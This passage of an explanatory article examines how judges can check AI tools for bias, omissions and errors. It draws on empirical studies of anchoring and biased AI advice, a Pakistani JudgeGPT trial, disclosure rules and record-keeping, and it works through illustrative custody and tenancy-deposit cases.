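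Posner and Saran are nevertheless sceptical of AI judges. They argue that GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of law students, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a beginner can still apply a precedent correctly. Their better argument is that no legislature can foresee every case, and judges sometimes have to depart from the usual approach to avoid an absurd or unjust result.

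Consistent answers can also be wrong. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 apparently always chose the law of the state where both parties lived. That choice was correct under South Dakota's standard, as the designers read it, but wrong under Wyoming's rule.

When a strict rule applies, someone with authority has already made the value choice. A tool that applies the rule consistently carries out that choice, and any departure from it is an error that a court can find and correct.

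An open legal standard leaves the choice to the judge in each case. If a tool used for that choice consistently leans one way, its lean works like an extra rule that no legislature has passed. A legislature that wants more consistent sentences can publish a guideline that defendants can read and appeal courts can interpret. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that deciding which biases to remove is itself an ethical choice, so a supplier can't avoid the problem by promising to remove every bias.

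### Four checks on an answer

A summary or a clerk's draft can contain a hidden weighting of the factors in a case, even if the judge never asks an AI tool to weigh them. The checks below can expose it, and judges can apply them without the tool where their court's guidance forbids using AI for legal analysis.

The judge can ask the model to state the value premise behind a summary, using a prompt such as "What would a reader have to consider most important for this summary to favour one side? Quote the sentences that depend on it." The reply may not describe what produced the summary. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who considers a ruling's social effects, it still upheld the conviction and added policy reasons for doing so. The judge should therefore treat the stated premise as a claim to test against the law.

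In a new conversation, the judge can **ask for the strongest case for the opposite result**, based only on facts in the file, with page numbers. It helps to ask for another person's argument instead of asking the model to change its own answer. GPT-4o predicted that, of five fictional judges with different philosophies, two would uphold the conviction in the war crimes appeal, two would reverse it and one would be undecided. When told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

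A model can argue well for either side, so a persuasive case for the opposite conclusion doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. The judge should look for facts that appear in only one of the two answers and check them against the case file.

Courts can check an answer by changing the order and framing of the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral answers. In a live case, the judge can ask for the same summary with the parties' statements in the opposite order. Court staff testing a tool on closed files can also phrase the same question in two ways, for example in a case where a parent wants to move away with a child.

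| "Should the court allow the move?" | "Should the court forbid the move?" | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model favours the move both times |
| No | Yes | The model opposes the move both times |
| No | No | The wording may be deciding the answer |
| Yes | Yes | The wording may be deciding the answer |

The first two rows show only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer may still be biased. Lee, Song and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the double "no", but sometimes shifted them towards a double "yes".

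More detail in the question may also help. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. More specific prompts reduced the bias by up to 14.9%.

**The judge should weigh the factors.** The tool can list the factors specified by law and the evidence on each, with page numbers, but it should not score or rank them. The judge should also remove words such as "significant" and "minor" from the answer, because they express a judgment about weight less obviously than a score or ranking does.

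### A parent's move to Prague

The Czech divorce study by Harašta and colleagues shows how widely models can differ on a child's best interests, the guiding principle of Czech law on care after divorce. The table shows how much of the children's time each model gave a parent who had moved them to Prague, about three hours away, and changed their school without the other parent's consent.

| Model | Average share for Parent1 after moving the children |
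|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 | 49% |
| GPT-5 nano | 58% |

All four models got the same facts and instruction to apply Czech law, with neutral labels for the parents. Claude's figure suggests that it counted the move heavily against the parent. GPT-5 nano may have given more weight to leaving the children in their new home, but its reasons are unknown without the full replies. Gemini's answers varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

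Now suppose that a mother in Brno asks a court for permission to move to Prague with her nine-year-old son, Tomáš. She has found a permanent job there, and her sister lives nearby. Tomáš stays with his father every Wednesday night and for two nights every other weekend. The judge asks an approved tool to summarise the file and gets this:

"The mother has secured permanent work and family support in Prague. The move would reduce midweek contact with the father, which video calls could partly replace. Tomáš has some worries about changing school."

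The judge asks which value judgment the summary relies on. The tool replies that the summary favours the move on the assumption that a child benefits most from the security of the parent he mainly lives with. That view is reasonable, but it isn't the first priority in law. The Czech Constitutional Court's conditions for alternating care include preserving the child's family bonds and taking his wishes into account.

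The judge then asks, in a new conversation, for the strongest case against the move. The father has taken Tomáš to speech therapy every Wednesday for four years, which the summary left out but the reply includes. According to the reply, Tomáš told a social worker he did not want to go. The judge opens the social worker's report and finds that neither the summary nor the reply described the boy's wishes accurately. He had said he did not want to go "if Dad can't come to my matches".

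The tool's description of the move changes from "reducing midweek contact" to "ending" the Wednesday visits when the father's statement comes first. The judge replaces both phrases with a count of nights. Tomáš now spends eight nights in every four weeks with his father and would spend four if only the weekends continued.

At the hearing, the judge asks both parents whether the speech therapy could continue in Prague and how the father would get to the matches. The mother has found a therapist near the new school, but the father works every other Saturday and would miss half the matches. The judge has to decide how much that matters to Tomáš, and whether his mother's job and his aunt's help are worth four fewer nights with his father.

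## Reaching the decision and recording how AI was used

An AI summary can change a judge's decision even if the judge checks every sentence of it against the file. Suppose a judge working alone would award a tenant £600, but first reads an AI draft that suggests £200. The judge thinks £200 is too low and settles on £500. The evidence supports £500 about as well as £600, so nothing looks wrong, but the tenant gets £100 less because the judge read the draft first.

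This pull towards the first figure or opinion a person sees is called anchoring. A simple formula describes it:

final award = judge's own figure + pull × (draft's figure − judge's own figure)

In the example, the pull is 0.25, because 600 + 0.25 × (200 − 600) = 500. If a tool's drafts are usually £400 too low for one group of tenants, a pull of that size costs each of them £100 on average, even if the judges raise the figure in every draft.

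The figures are invented, but anchoring does influence judges. Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges whose decisions were influenced by anchoring and by how a problem was framed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists further studies of anchoring and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in judges. It also reports extreme differences between judges' decisions in randomly assigned asylum cases, so decisions made without AI are not a neutral standard either.

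Omissions are a separate problem, because confirming all 12 statements in a summary won't reveal a thirteenth fact that the tool left out.

### Experiments with biased advice

The most direct evidence on biased AI advice comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants in 1,526 scenarios. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Names and student societies indicated the applicants' race, and the researchers matched the work histories for quality. Some scenarios came with no AI recommendations, some with even-handed ones, and some with recommendations that favoured white or non-white applicants.

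Participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no recommendations or even-handed ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They followed recommendations that contradicted common racial stereotypes as well as ones that matched them, so existing prejudice alone doesn't explain their choices. Previous experience of hiring or of AI made no difference.

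Because the applicants were about equally good, participants had little reason to reject the advice. A judge with a clear statute to apply would probably resist it more. But many discretionary decisions are close, and in those a judge may have similarly little reason to reject the advice.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one when the score was labelled as coming from an AI.

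Neither result gives a rate that a court can apply to its own judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most research treats a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait, although the experiment's design also affects it. A different deadline or screen layout could produce a different figure.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

A much larger experiment, with real judges, found no sign of harm. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves Pakistani judgments and statutes. Another 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

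Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. At the median share of trained judges, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals per resolved case did not rise. Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 of the judges' opinions from before and after the trial. They found little evidence that gender or religious bias in the language had increased.

The writing may have improved. A GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after, and rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for the trained group and 42% for the group without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers' combined assessment matched the model's 70.6% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%). However, the model may have been biased towards text that another GPT model had helped to write.

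The evidence on bias is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Judges submitted the opinions as coursework, so they could have chosen their best ones. If a tool left a fact out of a summary and the judge then left it out of the opinion, a measure of biased language wouldn't detect the omission. The appeal figures cover less than a year after the first training course, which is too short a period to show how often higher courts reversed the decisions. The researchers also didn't give judges deliberately biased answers, so the trial can't show whether judges would have resisted them.

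In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of prompts to ask for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the point and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right outcome or writing reasons with little input from the judge.

### Deciding first and reading the file

The simplest protection against anchoring is for the judge to form a provisional view before seeing the AI answer. Several judges recommend or follow this order. Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal wants judges to use AI to validate their own research, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026). Lauwers cited studies suggesting that people who start with AI understand the problem poorly and don't remember the answers.

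Sir Colin Birss finishes writing a judgment before asking the judiciary's chatbot to look for inconsistencies in it, Law360 reports. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after deciding the case and only in an area of law Rodriguez knows well.

These working habits don't come from test results. Participants in the hiring experiment saw the CVs and recommendations together, so the experiment can't show whether deciding before seeing the recommendations would have protected them.

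Recording a first view can also make a judge less willing to change it. Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that AI can magnify a judge's confirmation bias. A judge who has written "tenant not credible" may readily accept an AI summary that agrees. The provisional note should therefore be short and include what would change the judge's mind, such as a receipt or a witness.

Reading the underlying documents is the check most likely to reveal an omission, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says judges must always do it. It works best before the judge reads the summary, because afterwards the judge may look mainly for the facts in it. CEPEJ describes a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a tool's efficiency stops consulting the original documents and case-law databases.

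A brief check is sometimes enough to catch an error. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* notes that the links in the annulled Quebec arbitration award led to completely different judgments, so the arbitrator could have discovered the problem by opening one link.

### Second readers, training and warnings

A second reader helps only if they work independently. Two people who start from the same AI summary can miss the same omission, just as several models can repeat the same false claim. The education experts in Goulas and colleagues' experiment were in effect second readers, and an AI label made them correct harsh scores less fully. In an important case, the second reader should get the file without the summary.

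The evidence from judges is strongest for training, though it is mainly about how they use a tool. In the Pakistani trial, judges with specific training sent about 212 more prompts than the group without access, while those who had the tool and only the general course sent 25 more. The specific training was six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It shifted use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. The researchers did not measure whether trained judges caught more of the tool's errors.

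Personal experience of errors may do more than lectures to encourage checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across any. This may partly be because students who check more find more fabrications. Still, courses could give judges practice summaries with planted errors, including missing facts. Schlegel's advice to start with issues whose answers the judge already knows would have a similar effect.

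The Quebec pilot included weekly meetings on the tools' risks, and 89% of respondents to its final survey said the limitations were understandable and manageable, according to the Superior Court of Québec. That figure measures the judges' confidence and does not show how many errors they caught.

Wilson and colleagues tested an exercise closer to bias training. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations. Taking it first could produce a 13% increase in their selection of applicants who went against racial stereotypes. Because the applicants were equally qualified, this shows that the exercise influenced choices but doesn't show that it made them more accurate.

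General warnings seem to have little effect. Participants who thought the AI recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed the bias in those recommendations in some circumstances. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues similarly found, in three survey experiments, that law enforcement and legal professionals expressed scepticism about algorithms but were willing to use them. A more specific warning, such as "this tool often misses cash payments", might work better because the judge would know what to look for, but these experiments did not test one.

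Judges also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to identify its errors. When John and colleagues tested chatbots on Indian contract law, Meta AI had a high-confidence error rate of 31.7%. It often applied pre-amendment rules, and its average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10.

Courts can avoid making it easier for judges to agree with an AI tool than to disagree. CEPEJ says that judges should be free to refuse AI suggestions and should not have to give specific reasons for doing so. If a court required an explanation only when judges disagreed with the tool, a busy judge would have a reason to agree.

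### Whether to tell the parties

CEPEJ recommends that courts document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making. It says the parties have a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted with. The guidance for England and Wales, by contrast, says judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment.

Under the English position, an AI tool is much like a textbook or an assistant's memo. The parties can challenge the judge's stated reasons, and an appeal court can correct them. Disclosing every AI spelling correction would help nobody and might encourage appeals about software. Argentina's Chubut court also held that appeal courts review a judge's reasons rather than the tools used.

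A party can't tell from a judge's stated reasons whether an AI tool left out half the evidence. A party who suspects bias also needs to know which tool the judge used and what the judge asked it. CEPEJ's rule gives parties a starting point, though it can be hard to apply. For example, if a judge reads an AI summary and then writes every word of the decision, AI has arguably still assisted with the account of the facts.

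Disclosing AI use can also reassure people too easily. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than human ones. The gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even with little scrutiny, though for some groups it only narrowed. A statement that "a judge reviewed the AI output" could therefore increase trust even if the review was poor. The statement should describe what the tool did and how the judge checked its output.

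Justice Jill Presser of Ontario's Superior Court argues in Law Times that courts should tell the public how they will and will not use AI. A court could publish a list of its approved tools and tasks, record its AI use in each file, and add a sentence to the decision when AI output influenced its content. The English guidance neither requires nor prohibits that sentence.

Whatever the disclosure rule is, the parties must be able to respond to material that could count against them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission includes contestability and procedural fairness among its eight proposed principles for AI in courts. CEPEJ calls for all parties to have equal access to AI-generated outputs, which could be read to include even a judge's private working notes. A narrower practical test is whether the material could affect the result and whether the parties have had a chance to respond to it.

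| What the AI tool supplied | Should the judge put it to the parties? |
|---|---|
| Spelling corrections to a finished decision | No |
| A list of dates already in the file | Only if the judge may draw a new point from it |
| A contradiction in a witness's account | Yes, before holding it against the witness |
| A statute or case that neither side mentioned | Yes, if it could change the result |
| A fact from outside the file | Yes, with its original source, or leave it out |

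### What to record

The record should be short enough that judges will keep it. It should include the tool and its version, the exact question, the answer, the checks made and any corrections. Without the exact wording and the version, nobody could repeat the question for an appeal.

The software can save the first three entries automatically, leaving the judge to add the checks and corrections. The English guidance tells judges to discuss AI use with their clerks and other staff, so the record should cover staff use too. The court can also compare corrections from many cases to find errors that a tool repeats. Local law on the secrecy of deliberations determines who else may see the record.

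### A deposit dispute in Leeds

Suppose a district judge in Leeds is hearing a dispute over a £900 tenancy deposit. Lan Nguyen, who had recently moved from Vietnam, rented Karen Holt's flat from 2 September 2024 to 31 August 2025. Holt kept the whole deposit, £500 for unpaid rent and £400 to replace a stained carpet. Nguyen wants the deposit back, plus a penalty because Holt took 22 days to protect it in an official scheme.

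The judge reads the file first. Nguyen wrote her statement in Vietnamese and translated it with an app, and the file contains only the English version. The judge then writes a provisional note: "Rent probably paid, see Holt's text message, page 14. How old is the carpet, and who knew about the leaking window? Check the time limit for protecting the deposit."

Court guidance allows the judge to use an approved tool for summaries and for reminders of law the judge can verify. The court service has run paired tests on this version of the tool, varying the names. The judge replaces the parties' names with labels and asks two questions.

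| Record | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Approved assistant, version 4.2, web access off, 12 January 2026 | Same |
| Question | "Under the law of England in force on 2 September 2024, how long did a landlord have to protect a deposit? Name the section." | "Summarise both statements and the messages in 200 words, with page numbers." |
| Answer | 14 days, Housing Act 2004, section 213 | Full summary saved with the file |
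| Checks | Read section 213 as in force on that date | Compared with the file and the provisional note; repeated with the statements in the opposite order |
| Corrections | Limit was 30 days; answer rejected | Added the message on page 14; removed "claims", the apology and the unsourced carpet lifespan |

The first answer was out of date. The limit was originally 14 days, but Parliament extended it to 30 from April 2012. The current penalty is one to three times the deposit, so a judge who relied on the tool's 14-day limit would have ordered Holt to pay between £900 and £2,700. But she owed no penalty, because day 22 was within the 30-day limit and she had given Nguyen the required information in time.

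In the summary, Nguyen "claims" to have paid the £500 in cash and has no receipt. The summary left out Holt's text message, "Got the 500, thanks", which the judge had already noted. When the judge put Nguyen's statement first, the summary used "explained" for Nguyen and "claimed" for Holt, so the judge disregarded both verbs.

The summary also treated Nguyen's message "Sorry about the carpet" as an admission of fault. At the hearing, she told the judge through an interpreter that she had been sorry for Holt's trouble, and the judge gave the apology no weight.

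The tool had added that carpets last about ten years, a figure that was not in the file. The judge asked both parties about this. Holt produced a receipt from August 2017 and a manufacturer's leaflet giving a ten-year life, and Nguyen accepted them. The carpet therefore had two years left, worth £80 of the £400 (400 × 2 ÷ 10).

The judge still had to decide who should bear that £80. Rain from the leaking window had caused the stain. Nguyen's statement said that she had told "the landlord's sister" about the leak in March, while Holt said that nobody had told her. The judge weighed this without the tool and wrote these reasons:

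"Ms Holt protected the deposit on day 22, within the 30 days that section 213 allowed, so she owes no penalty. Her text message shows that Ms Nguyen paid the £500. Ms Nguyen told a relative about the leak but did not tell Ms Holt, and the stain spread over several months. Ms Nguyen must pay £80 for the carpet, and Ms Holt must return £820."

The English guidance does not require the judge to mention the tool. To follow CEPEJ, the judge could add: "An approved AI tool summarised the statements and messages, and I corrected its summary against the file."

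The decision still contains an error. Nguyen's original statement contained the phrase "chị chủ nhà". "Chị" means "older sister", but Vietnamese speakers also use it politely for a woman slightly older than themselves, and here the phrase means "the landlady". The translation app had translated "chị" as a family term. Nguyen had in fact told Holt about the leak in March, and should have received the full £900.

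The judge and the tool both worked from the English version, so repeating the summary or reversing the statements could not reveal the mistake. The interpreter could have corrected it, but the judge asked Nguyen only about the apology. Asking Holt whether she had a sister would also have exposed it.
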